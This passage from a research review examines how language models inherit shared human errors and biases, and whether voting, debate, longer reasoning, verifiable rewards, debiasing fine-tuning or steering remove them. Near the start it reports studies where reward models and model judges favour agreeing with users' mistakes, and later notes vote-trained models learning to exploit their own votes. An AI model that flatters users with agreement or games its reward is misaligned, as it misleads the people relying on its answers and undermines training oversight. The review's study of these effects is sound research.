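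The same calculation favours the truth when raters prefer corrections. To see which case is more common, Shapira and colleagues took prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, increasing the number of answers made agreement more common on these prompts and less common on the others.

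Raters may reward agreement because it seems supportive, or because they hold the same mistaken belief as the user. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answers. Common cognitive biases are a particular concern because even a rater who has never met the user may share them.

This pressure may also come from language models that act as judges in training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with another language model as the judge. Instructions that stressed values such as empathy and social harmony raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points, compared with instructions that played those values down.

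### A preference for familiar answers

Raters also tend to prefer text that sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The answer that a base model found more probable tended to receive a higher rating for helpfulness. In their account, the reward includes a term α log p(y), where α is the strength of the preference for familiar text. Putting this into the formula for the trained model gives

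new probability ∝ p(y)^(1 + αβ) × e^(β × true quality)

Raising p(y) to a power above 1 has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If αβ = 1, it is equivalent to a temperature of 0.5, which raised the shared error's probability from 45% to 56% in the earlier example of 100 texts. The quality term can counteract this if raters recognise the correct answer, but if they make the same mistake as the texts' writers, both terms raise the error's probability. A preference for familiar text could therefore strengthen a bias that pretraining had made only somewhat more common than the correct answer.

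Language models used as judges show a similar preference. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that they favour text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it, and itself reports that fine-tuning barely changes this. So replacing human raters with a language model might not remove the pressure towards common answers.

### Changing only the text

To find out whether biased text causes biased models, researchers would need to train the same model on different corpora and keep everything else fixed, such as its size, design, objective and fine-tuning. One corpus might contain many anchored estimates, another a few, and a third none, with the same topics and similar wording in all three. Each version would need several random seeds, since chance alone can change a bias score considerably. If the text were responsible, the bias should grow with the share of anchored estimates. If models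 trained without anchored estimates were just as biased, the cause would have to be something else, such as the network's design or a shortcut the model had found.

Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one model on different corpora but called it "costly and unrealistic". No one appears to have published such an experiment on cognitive biases. Krestnikov's work with false algebra rules has a similar design but does not involve errors that people commonly make.

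The closest large-scale study, *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), concerns social stereotypes. It tested 25 one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their pretraining data. The models chose between sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. Changing the data had different effects on different stereotypes, but the overall pattern stayed much the same. On one benchmark, models trained on one corpus preferred the stereotype in 61% of cases, those trained on another in 62%, and those trained on a mixture of the two in 63%.

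Training text may still matter. Yahia and colleagues also counted how often the relevant words appeared together in the training data of two other models. From early in pretraining, these models favoured a stereotype more strongly when its words were more closely associated in the text. The 25 corpora may have produced similar models because they all contained similar stereotypes. Comparing corpora could miss the effect of text on cognitive biases for the same reason, since different collections of web pages are written by people who make the same mistakes. An informative experiment would have to directly change the amount of biased reasoning in the text.

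Cost is less of an obstacle for small models. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) proposes using models trained on small corpora to test changes to pretraining data, again for social bias. However, a model has to be able to answer a question before an irrelevant detail can skew its answer. Yahia and colleagues found that models early in training often could not give a valid answer, so they compared the probabilities of whole sentences instead. A small-scale test of anchoring could similarly measure how putting an irrelevant number first changes the probability of each possible estimate.

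## Whether longer reasoning or more votes remove bias

Training a bias out of a model takes data, money and some idea of where the bias came from. Changing how the finished model answers is cheaper. A user can let it reason for longer before answering, or collect many answers and combine them.

The case for longer reasoning comes from psychology. Dual-process theories hold that biases such as anchoring and framing come from fast, intuitive judgement, and that slower deliberation can override it. If a reasoning model's written steps work like deliberation, writing more steps should reduce its biases.

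### More reasoning on the same questions

Obada Kraishan tested this prediction in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, using 30 of Malberg and colleagues' business decisions, five for each of six biases: anchoring, framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias, availability bias (judging by the examples that come to mind) and escalation of commitment (putting more into a failing project because of what one has already spent). Seven models from four families answered each version of each question ten times, for 12,350 calls.

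Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 can answer with or without reasoning, so each served as its own comparison. DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3 always reason, so Kraishan compared them with related models that don't. Kraishan also limited the length of the reasoning and recorded how many tokens the models used. The table shows the averages.

| Limit (tokens) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (reasoning version) |
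|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Only Claude kept to the limits and reasoned more as they rose. For GPT-5.1, the service that relayed the requests converted the three higher limits to the same effort setting. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the 1,024 limit and reasoned at length even when told not to. A study that recorded only the requested limits would have treated them as four different amounts of reasoning.

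Reasoning did not reliably reduce bias. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift in the models' answers, ignoring direction, was 0.03 larger with reasoning than without it (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.07). No model's bias reliably fell as it used more tokens. Claude's shifts stayed about the same size when it went from no reasoning to several hundred tokens.

Anchoring was the only one of the six biases in the human direction, with an average score of 0.16. Of the other five, only framing was reliably reversed, at −0.34. Availability bias was close to zero.

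The largest score in either direction, −0.59 for loss aversion, may not reflect an error. Kraishan notes that a model would produce this result if it chose the option that pays more on average. In that case the measure counts a defensible way of choosing as a bias, and a model that used its reasoning to calculate average payoffs more consistently would look more biased. The study is therefore better evidence against a large, general benefit from reasoning than evidence about any one bias. It also covers fairly short reasoning, averaging at most about 3,400 tokens on any question.

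One simple change to the prompt did seem to reduce anchoring. When Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, the anchoring score fell on all five questions, but by an average of only 0.015, about a tenth of the effect. With so few questions, the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

### Studies that found less anchoring

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* that reasoning models resist anchors better. They had pairs of models haggle over 161 items from a dataset of Craigslist adverts. In one condition they told the seller to open with a price above its target, and in another they also warned the buyer about this tactic. The table shows how much the buyer lost compared with an ordinary negotiation. A loss of 1 equals the whole gap between the buyer's target price and the highest price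 the researchers considered acceptable.

| Buyer | Loss without a warning | Loss with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning model) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning model built from Qwen2.5) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

QwQ lost less than Qwen2.5 in both conditions, and it lost nothing when warned. OpenAI's o1 did better than GPT-4o only with the warning. In one apartment negotiation with an opening price of $2,850, both buyers had been warned about the tactic. GPT-4o settled at $2,400, while o1 held out for $1,950.

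However, a smaller loss doesn't necessarily mean less anchoring, because a buyer that haggles stubbornly will pay less no matter how the opening price affects its judgement. QwQ and Qwen2.5 also differ in both their training and how long they reason, so longer reasoning may not explain the difference in their results. Kraishan avoids that problem for Claude and GPT-5.1 by comparing the same model with reasoning on and off.

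*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100 questions about quantities, such as the number of fjords in Norway. Some began by asking whether the answer was above or below a given number, and others only mentioned an irrelevant number, such as a slot machine result. A large Qwen3 model with reasoning showed clear anchoring on 22% of the questions, DeepSeek-R1 on 25%, GPT-4o on 27% and the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, on 61%.

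The two reasoning models did best, but they were only a few questions ahead of GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues did not test versions of the same models without reasoning, so the difference could come from size or knowledge. A model that can recall how many fjords Norway has can answer without relying on the number in the question. Prompting two smaller models to think carefully made anchoring slightly more common. A two-step prompt, in which the model first set out a standard for its answer, reduced anchoring in Llama 3.1 from 35% of questions to 25% but made no difference overall in Qwen2.5.

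Differences between the tasks may explain part of the conflict. Kraishan's anchoring questions concern business decisions, where no calculation can show that an anchored figure is too high, whereas a buyer in a negotiation has a target price to return to. In Sadhu and colleagues' test, the stated rules determined the answer, and extended reasoning almost eliminated Qwen3-32B's failure to revise its conclusions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, likewise found that writing out the steps made GPT-4.1 mini about seven percentage points more accurate on difficult science questions and competition mathematics. It seems plausible that reasoning corrects a bias when the steps can lead to a result that contradicts the first impression, but these studies also used different models. To check, researchers could add an irrelevant number to questions with and without a checkable answer,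 and give both to the same models with reasoning on and off.

### Votes among one model's answers

The other easy remedy is to repeat the question. In self-consistency voting, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, a model answers a question many times, reasoning afresh each time, and the most common final answer becomes its response. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) cites evidence that this improves accuracy on reasoning problems with discrete answers, and that the gains grow with the number of samples.

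Voting works well on such problems because calculation mistakes tend to produce many different wrong numbers, while correct solutions all reach the same answer. Voting resembles sampling at a low temperature, but it compares final answers, so it isn't affected when two wrong answers begin with the same word or when correct explanations use different wording.

Voting still depends on the correct answer being the most common one. In both cases of the earlier 100-text example, 40% of the answers were correct. If a model's samples follow the first case, with 12 different wrong answers at 5% each, a vote among 101 samples almost always picks the correct answer. If they follow the second, with one wrong answer at 45%, the vote is right only about 27% of the time, compared with 40% for a single sample. With 1,001 samples, the vote is right about 4% of the time.

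A user who sees only the votes can't tell which pattern produced them. Ding examined how well agreement indicates correctness, using 265,000 samples that 53 people on a university course had collected from three GPT-4.1 models. On a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Samples from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often, but the model was slightly more accurate. When it wrote out its steps, 28% of its high-agreement answers were wrong.

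Many of these confident errors recurred. On 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tested it, even though they wrote their own prompts. Part of this agreement came from the questions' layout. Both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained, and shuffling the options lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 50% to 29% in a test of 48 questions. Taking more samples would repeat this bias without revealing it.

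### Thirty answers to a Fermi problem

Fortuna and Bertalanič measured how much of a model's error can be removed by voting. They used Fermi problems, which ask for quantities people can only estimate, such as the amount of coffee drunk at a conference. Fifteen open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters gave 2.51 million answers to 529 of these problems before any model saw another's answer.

The researchers measured errors in powers of ten, so that an estimate 100 times too high has an error of 2 and one 100 times too low has an error of −2. They then split the error of each answer into three parts:

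error = μ + c + u

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, c is the extra error that its answers to this question share, and u is the error that varies from one answer to the next. Averaging a model's answers to a question reduces only u. As before, μ and c together are the shared error and u is the scatter, but the shared error can now be upward on one question and downward on another.

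For the typical model, c accounted for 90.6% of the variance in its errors across questions. Averaging an unlimited number of answers would remove only the other 9.4%, which would reduce the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) by at most about 5%. The study's main measure was the average size of the error, with each error capped at five powers of ten. On that measure, averaging thirty answers from the same model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, and by 5.4% in the best case.

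To test how much averaging would help without a shared error, they randomly flipped the signs of the errors on each question, so that overestimates and underestimates balanced. Averaging thirty of these altered answers reduced the error by 74% to 79%. The real answers were as independent as repeated draws from one model should be, but averaging them did not improve on a single answer because they scattered around the wrong value. By the effective-number formula, thirty of them were equivalent to about 1.1 answers.

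In four of the models, raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 made the answers about four times as spread out but changed the error of the group average by no more than about 1%.

The study does not identify the source of the shared errors, though the source makes no difference to averaging. Fortuna and Bertalanič suggest that the models may have learned the same things from similar text, that some questions may be misleading, and that the answer key contains mistakes, although they found only 5.5% of its answers suspect. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, switching at around two million. People also pull their estimates towards the middle of a range, which is partly sensible when they are unsure. This pattern explained only about 17% of the models' shared error, so most of that error probably consists of separate mistakes about particular quantities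 rather than one general bias.

The result may not carry over to reasoning models, because the researchers had switched off extended reasoning and one of their two prompts asked for the answer before the explanation. Self-consistency gets much of its variety from differences in how a model reasons before it answers, and these models had less opportunity to do that reasoning.

Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLM World Models*, reported much larger gains from combining a model's guesses. They asked 15 questions, such as how many marbles fill a measuring cup, had each model reason step by step 30 times, and took the median answer. They measured error as a multiple of the true value. For Llama 2 70B, the error fell from 29.2 for a single low-temperature answer to 0.49 for the median. For GPT-4, it barely changed, from 1.04 to 1.00, which is also the error from answering zero.

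Weaker models sometimes give absurdly large answers, and taking the median discards them. Chuang and colleagues suspected this explained the gains but found no consistent link between the gains and the answers' spread or skew. Fortuna and Bertalanič used the same 15 questions with a measure that limits the influence of extreme answers. Their median gain was only 2.1%, but one model's error fell by 21.7%. The shared part of the error was also smaller on these questions than on the Fermi problems, which left more error for averaging to remove.

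### Several estimates in one reply

People can improve an estimate somewhat by making a second one and averaging the two, although averaging with another person's estimate helps more. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tried a version of this on models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in which the model lists five estimates in one reply, with a weight for each. The questions covered anchoring, hindsight, base rates and other biases.

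Jhang specified 45 statistical tests in advance. Eleven gave a reliable result, though not all of those compared giving five estimates with giving one. Only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had decided would matter, and it was a change for the worse. A model that learns an event has happened should say the event is certain, but OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b fell short of certainty by about 11 percentage points more when it gave five estimates than when it gave one. On the same test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did about four points better with five estimates.

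The results for anchoring were also mixed. Jhang told the models that a number came from a random generator and measured how far their estimates followed it, on a scale where 1 means the estimates moved as far as the number did. Using five estimates instead of one reduced the effect in the small Qwen3-8B from 0.95 to 0.34, but increased it in the larger gpt-oss-120b from 0.04 to 0.20. Jhang had not planned these two comparisons as formal tests. GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates also moved little, but it could already answer too many of the questions correctly for the test to be informative.

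In a later experiment, asking the models for weights increased their errors on probability problems by 2.75 percentage points. Averaging the five estimates with those weights instead of equally changed the errors by only about 0.05 points, so the request itself apparently made the estimates worse. In the same series of experiments, having the models work through the calculation in a few explicit steps brought errors close to zero, which again suggests that reasoning works best on questions with a calculable answer.

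Jhang also cites experiments by Lou and Sun in which the stronger GPT models remained anchored despite step-by-step reasoning and instructions to ignore the anchor.

### Different models, the same mistakes

When one model's answers share an error, asking other models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, the figures for 349 models were 42% and 13%.

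Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed on more wrong answers. But more accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. This weakens the hope that better models will check each other more effectively. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the overlap among accurate models. If the key is wrong, two good models that both give the true answer will appear to share an error, and such cases make up a larger part of a good model's apparent errors than of a weaker model's.

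Ding found the same tendency between GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's models in a small comparison of 46 science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of them and chose the same wrong option on 10. Chance alone would have produced about five matches, given how often each model picked each option. The models were also confident about these shared mistakes. Their agreement would have made the wrong answers look well supported to a user who asked both.

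Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

P(both accept it) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4%. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this only to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but improving both models so that they accept 15% of false claims reduces it to 6.8%. A moderately better pair can therefore be safer than a moderately more varied one.

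Gorbett and colleagues measured these two correlations, one averaged over pairs of models from the same family and the other over pairs from different families. They used probes that classified claims as true or false based on each model's internal activity. Pairs from different families shared mistakes less often than same-family pairs with one kind of probe (8.9% versus 9.8%), but more often with another (8.9% versus 8.4%). In the models' written answers, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

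Researchers can detect some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite statements, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If two models accept both statements, each has made a mistake. But this check misses coherent errors, in which a model consistently accepts the false statement and rejects the true one.

### Debate and deliberation

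Fortuna and Bertalanič found that discussion between copies of the same model left their shared error practically unchanged, although discussion might be expected to do more than counting votes because one model can point out another's mistake. The copies saw each other's estimates and revised their own over two further rounds. In groups of five, the spread of the estimates fell by 93%, and for most of the models, at least three of the five copies gave the same final number on at least half of the questions. The average error fell by 2.1% compared with a single answer, but each group had to produce 15 answers instead of one.

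This small gain did not depend on discussion. The error fell by about as much when each copy revised its estimate without seeing the others, though the estimates spread further apart. Discussion made the copies agree, but it would have been a mistake to take their agreement as a sign of accuracy.

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, got better results with groups of three different models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Each model first answered alone and gave its reasons. The three then exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds and tried to agree. The models estimated the number of discs in a jar from photographs, rated research papers, looked for sabotage in records of an AI system's work, and forecast football matches at the 2026 World Cup.

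In all four tasks, the agreed answer was more accurate than the average of the three opening answers. For the jars, the typical error fell from a factor of about 2.8 to about 2.5. Showing the models each other's numbers without discussion helped less. In the football forecasts, the combined groups were about as accurate as a betting market, even though they lacked the market's up-to-date news about the teams.

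Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues found that in the jar and research-paper tasks, discussion no longer improved on averaging the answers when all three members were copies of the same model. This agrees with the results for Fermi problems. Copies of a model have much the same knowledge and tendencies, so they can do little to correct each other.

However, mixed groups did not beat their best member. Gemini alone was more accurate than the groups at estimating discs and forecasting football, and Claude alone was more accurate at rating papers. Discussion may therefore work largely by moving the weaker models' answers towards the strongest model's. That would still be useful, because the best model differed between tasks and nobody could have been sure in advance which it would be. But the group would gain little on questions where its best member makes the same mistake as the others.

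The results for mixed groups in the Fermi study fit this account. Averaging the answers of five similarly accurate models reduced the error by 6.6% compared with the average for groups of copies, more than discussion among copies did. But none of the 4,928 possible mixed groups was significantly better than a group of copies of the most accurate model. Fortuna and Bertalanič also tried discussion in mixed groups but drew no conclusion, because a software fault gave some models the wrong numbers in about a third of those groups.

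None of these group experiments introduced a bias and then checked whether discussion removed it. Researchers could do this by showing an irrelevant number to every member of a mixed group, to only one member, or to none. If only one member has seen the number, the others can object that its estimate looks too high. If all have seen it, their opening estimates will probably have shifted in the same direction, and they may agree on an anchored figure without questioning it.

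## Training with checks from outside the text

A check from outside a group can contradict an error that all of its members share. For example, a computer can calculate the answer to Tversky and Kahneman's hospital question. If boys and girls are equally likely, the hospital with 15 births a day has over 60% boys on about 15% of days, and the hospital with 45 births a day does on about 7% of days. The calculation would give the same result even if every student in the class and every author in the corpus got the question wrong.

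A verifiable reward turns such a check into a training signal. The idealised formula for training on human ratings, p(y) × e^(β r(y)), also applies here, with β again measuring how strongly training favours rewarded answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 40%, a shared wrong answer 45%, and other wrong answers 15%. If only the correct answer earns a reward of 1, its probability rises to 93% at β = 3. If the most common answer earns the reward instead, the shared error rises to 94% and the correct answer falls to 4%. The check also helps when the correct answer is rare, raising its probability from 5% to 51% at the same β.

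### One round of training

Many developers use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, used to train a model on mathematics. Applied to the hospital question, one round would go like this:

1. The model receives the question and writes 16 answers, reasoning afresh each time. Suppose that four choose the smaller hospital, four the larger one, and eight say the two are about the same.
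2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one. The four correct answers get a reward of 1 and the other twelve get 0.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward, 0.25, from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, 0.43. The result, called the advantage, is +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one.
4. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the text of the correct answers more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to their advantages. Wilson and colleagues added up these adjustments over 256 questions before changing the model. The next round starts from the changed model.

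If the reward went to the most common answer instead, "about the same" would get an advantage of +1, and every other answer, including the four correct ones, would get −1.

The method can only strengthen answers that the model already produces. If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that finds the correct answer 1% of the time has only a 15% chance of producing it at least once in 16 attempts. The check also covers only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as sound reasoning, and a third of random guesses at the hospital question would be correct. Finally, if the person who wrote the answer key made the common mistake, training would reinforce it.

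### Human games and game results

Go programs offer a comparison between learning from people and learning from results. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict moves in about 30 million positions from human games, then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), started with only the rules and played against itself from the beginning, with the winner of each game as its training signal. After three days, it won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee.

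The two programs also differed in design, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of the human games. DeepMind therefore trained another network with AlphaGo Zero's design to predict human moves. This network was better at predicting what professionals would play, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within a day. If professionals all misjudge a certain kind of position, a good predictor of their moves has to reproduce the misjudgement, while a program that learns from results can drop it if the mistake makes it lose games.

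David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, apply this lesson to AI in general in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that a system trained to imitate human reasoning can inherit fallacies from it. Trained thousands of years ago, it might have explained physical events by the actions of spirits. Human ratings have a similar limit, because raters can't reward a good idea they don't recognise as good. Silver and Sutton want systems to learn mainly from the consequences of their actions, with rewards based on measurements such as a user's heart rate or exam results.

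Training with checks from outside the text would help with biased estimates and forecasts, which outcomes eventually show to be wrong. It is harder to apply to a manager's decision to launch a product, because the product may fail for reasons unrelated to the quality of the decision. Someone also has to choose what to measure. For preferences, such as whether to take a gamble, there may be no result that shows which choice was right.

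### When the model's own vote replaces the check

When no outside check is available, some developers reward a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. This can work surprisingly well, even though it sometimes rewards wrong answers. Wilson and colleagues explain this by examining the combined adjustment from a whole batch of questions. In the models they measured, less than 1% of the change in a model's answer to a question came from that question's own contribution to the adjustment. A wrong reward therefore matters mainly if it pushes the model in the same direction as other wrong rewards.

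To test this, they reversed some of the correct rewards, either at random or by a shared rule favouring short answers over long ones. They then estimated how closely the direction of the resulting adjustment matched that of the adjustment from correct rewards, on a scale from 1 (same direction) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite).

| Rewards reversed | At random | By a shared rule |
|---|---|---|
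| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

(Estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error.) Random errors in the reward cancelled out, while the same number of errors in a common direction eventually pushed the model the wrong way. Averaging over questions, like averaging over authors, therefore removes random errors but not shared ones. In the same model, majority votes gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of answers but scored 0.997, because their mistakes were specific to individual mathematics questions.

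Even so, the real check produced a better model. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 20 rounds with each kind of reward and tested it on 500 new problems. Single-answer accuracy rose by 24 percentage points after training with votes and 26 after training with the check. The accuracy of a majority vote among 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training with votes and to 84.5% after training with the check. A vote among 64 answers already removes most of the scatter, so the remaining errors are mainly ones that the answers share. Training with the check reduced these shared errors much more than training with votes did.

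Training on votes did correct some shared errors. Among the hardest problems, 66 initially had a wrong majority answer, and 13 of these had a correct one by the end. The model had apparently learned something from other questions that helped with these. But Wilson and colleagues expect vote-based rewards to fail on widely held misconceptions, which recur across many questions. Their training runs did not test this prediction, since they were short and covered only mathematics.

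Vote-based training can also become unstable. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites evidence that models improve at first and then collapse as they learn to exploit their own votes. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by adding an outside check. Another language model turns each solution into a short program and runs it. If the result matches the solution's answer, that answer counts as more than one vote.

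On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, a small Qwen model scored 7.7% without training, 15.8% after training on plain votes and 20.8% with the added check. On an easier set of problems, training on votes gave 73.0% and the check added only 1.6 points. The check probably helps more on hard problems because the majority is most often wrong on them. But it is not fully independent, because a language model writes the program. If the program is based on the same misreading of the question as the original solution, running it will confirm the mistake.

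### A proof that nobody had written

A model can go furthest beyond its human sources where a computer can check the result. In September 2026, OpenAI used an unreleased model to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up" under a smooth outside force, meaning the fluid's speed becomes infinite somewhere. This resolved one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a $1 million prize each. Quanta Magazine reports that a group of 10,000 AI agents found the result. According to an OpenAI account quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the agents took about 88 hours and produced roughly 130 billion tokens. Translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, took another 17 hours.

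A majority vote among authors could not have produced this proof, because no text contained one. How much the agents drew on human ideas is disputed. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges OpenAI started working on the problem after learning of a method he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denies this. The Lean check shows that the proof is correct, but not where its ideas came from.

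The proof also doesn't show how much verifiable rewards contributed to the model's ability. The formal check came after the agents had found their argument, and a check at that stage helps select an answer rather than train the model. If the check is reliable, thousands of failed attempts do little harm, because one success is enough and a computer can recognise it. Someone who asks thousands of agents whether to launch a product has no comparable way to pick out the best answer.

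### Do the gains carry over to judgement?

Training on checkable questions might teach general habits, such as testing a first impression, that also improve answers nobody can check. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how far such gains spread in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B on 5,000 prompts each, varying the prompts and the reward. The reward came either from checking the final answers or from a reward model that was not given the correct answers.

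| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Many subjects, answer check | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Chat requests, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

The gains from training on mathematics questions with checked answers carried over to programming, although the training questions contained almost no programming. They carried over only partly to open-ended requests. Adding more checkable questions did not make the transfer complete, since a model trained in a similar way on 46 times as many prompts scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval.

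However, the last column shows how often another language model preferred the answer to a reference answer, adjusted for length. This doesn't measure good judgement, and the judging model may share biases that the reward model picked up from people. The comparison shows that answer checks don't teach everything that makes a response appealing, but a less appealing response could still be less biased.

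More direct evidence on biases gives little reason to expect a large general improvement:

- Yahia and colleagues followed a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model through its later training. It preferred stereotyped sentences 59.9% of the time after training on preferences, and 59.4% after 1,200 further steps with verifiable rewards.
- *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) examined a bias towards harmless options in OLMo 3.1. It appeared when the developers trained the model on preferences between chat responses, and verifiable rewards either left it unchanged or increased it. A related reasoning model, whose preference data compared the quality of reasoning instead, never acquired the bias.
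- *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that confident false answers became more common both when developers trained on preferences and when they used verifiable rewards.
- *The Long Road to the Same Answer* notes that in Knipper and colleagues' tests, the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 resisted framing better than other models but showed no comparable gain on other biases.

The first two results concern social stereotypes and a preference for harmlessness, which mathematics questions would rarely expose. Training discourages an error only if the error lowers the reward. A model that ignores base rates will fail probability problems, so training on such problems should reduce that error. But a model whose budget recommendations drift towards an irrelevant number may never lose reward for it.

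### Fine-tuning on debiasing techniques

Researchers can train a model against a bias directly. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) adapted five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. In one, the model has to recognise a stereotype, imagine someone who contradicts it and describe that person in concrete detail. The others include taking another person's perspective and looking for information about them as an individual.

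Raj and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 500 examples mixed with 100 ordinary instructions. To create the examples, a language model wrote biased statements about many social groups, and Llama 3.3 wrote responses that worked through one of the techniques step by step. In a separate method, called revision, the model answers freely and then applies a technique to its own answer.

Revision produced most of the improvement, while fine-tuning alone produced modest and less consistent gains. The best combinations reduced the average bias score, which measures the distance from an unbiased result, to as little as 2%, while the model answered 90% of reasoning questions correctly. Some earlier methods reduced bias to similar levels but sharply lowered reasoning accuracy. A model that learned only from examples about gender also became less biased about other characteristics, by up to 14.8 percentage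 points. The main drawback is that revision requires the model to answer twice.

These results concern stereotypes, not errors such as anchoring. A stereotype is often visible in an answer, which gives the model something to recognise and revise, whereas an anchored estimate looks like any other estimate. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned to give answers that suit the benchmarks without changing how they process social information. Since Llama wrote the training examples, any mistakes in the answers it presented as unbiased could also pass to the new models.

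### Steering internal activity

Another approach, called steering, changes the model's internal activity while it answers and requires no retraining. *CogBias* used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they recommended a mental shortcut or warned against it. For each family of biases, it averaged the difference in activity between the two versions to get a "direction". It then subtracted a multiple of this direction at one layer of the network as the model generated its answer.

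In Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, the best settings reduced the bias score by 26% to 32%, at steering strengths of 1.6 to 3.0. The researchers tested Llama on 25 other benchmarks with much weaker steering, at a strength of 0.1, which reduced bias by only 5% to 9%. Its average score on those benchmarks fell by less than one point. In an early check with ten simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7% at a strength of 0.5.

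The test of Qwen's other abilities used stronger steering against judgement biases, the group that includes anchoring. Bias fell by 13.5%, but Qwen's average benchmark score fell by 19 points and its score on a medical exam fell by about 50 points.

It is also doubtful that the directions capture the biases, because subtracting a random direction of the same size worked about as well. For judgement biases in Llama, the learned direction lowered the bias score by 0.121 and random ones by 0.111. The difference was not statistically significant in any of the eight comparisons, which covered four families of biases in two models. The researchers point to a small overall advantage for the learned directions, but most of the reduction in bias may come from disrupting the model. The test for judgement biases counts an answer as biased if it differs from the answer to the control question, so a model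 too disrupted to respond to the added information could appear less biased.

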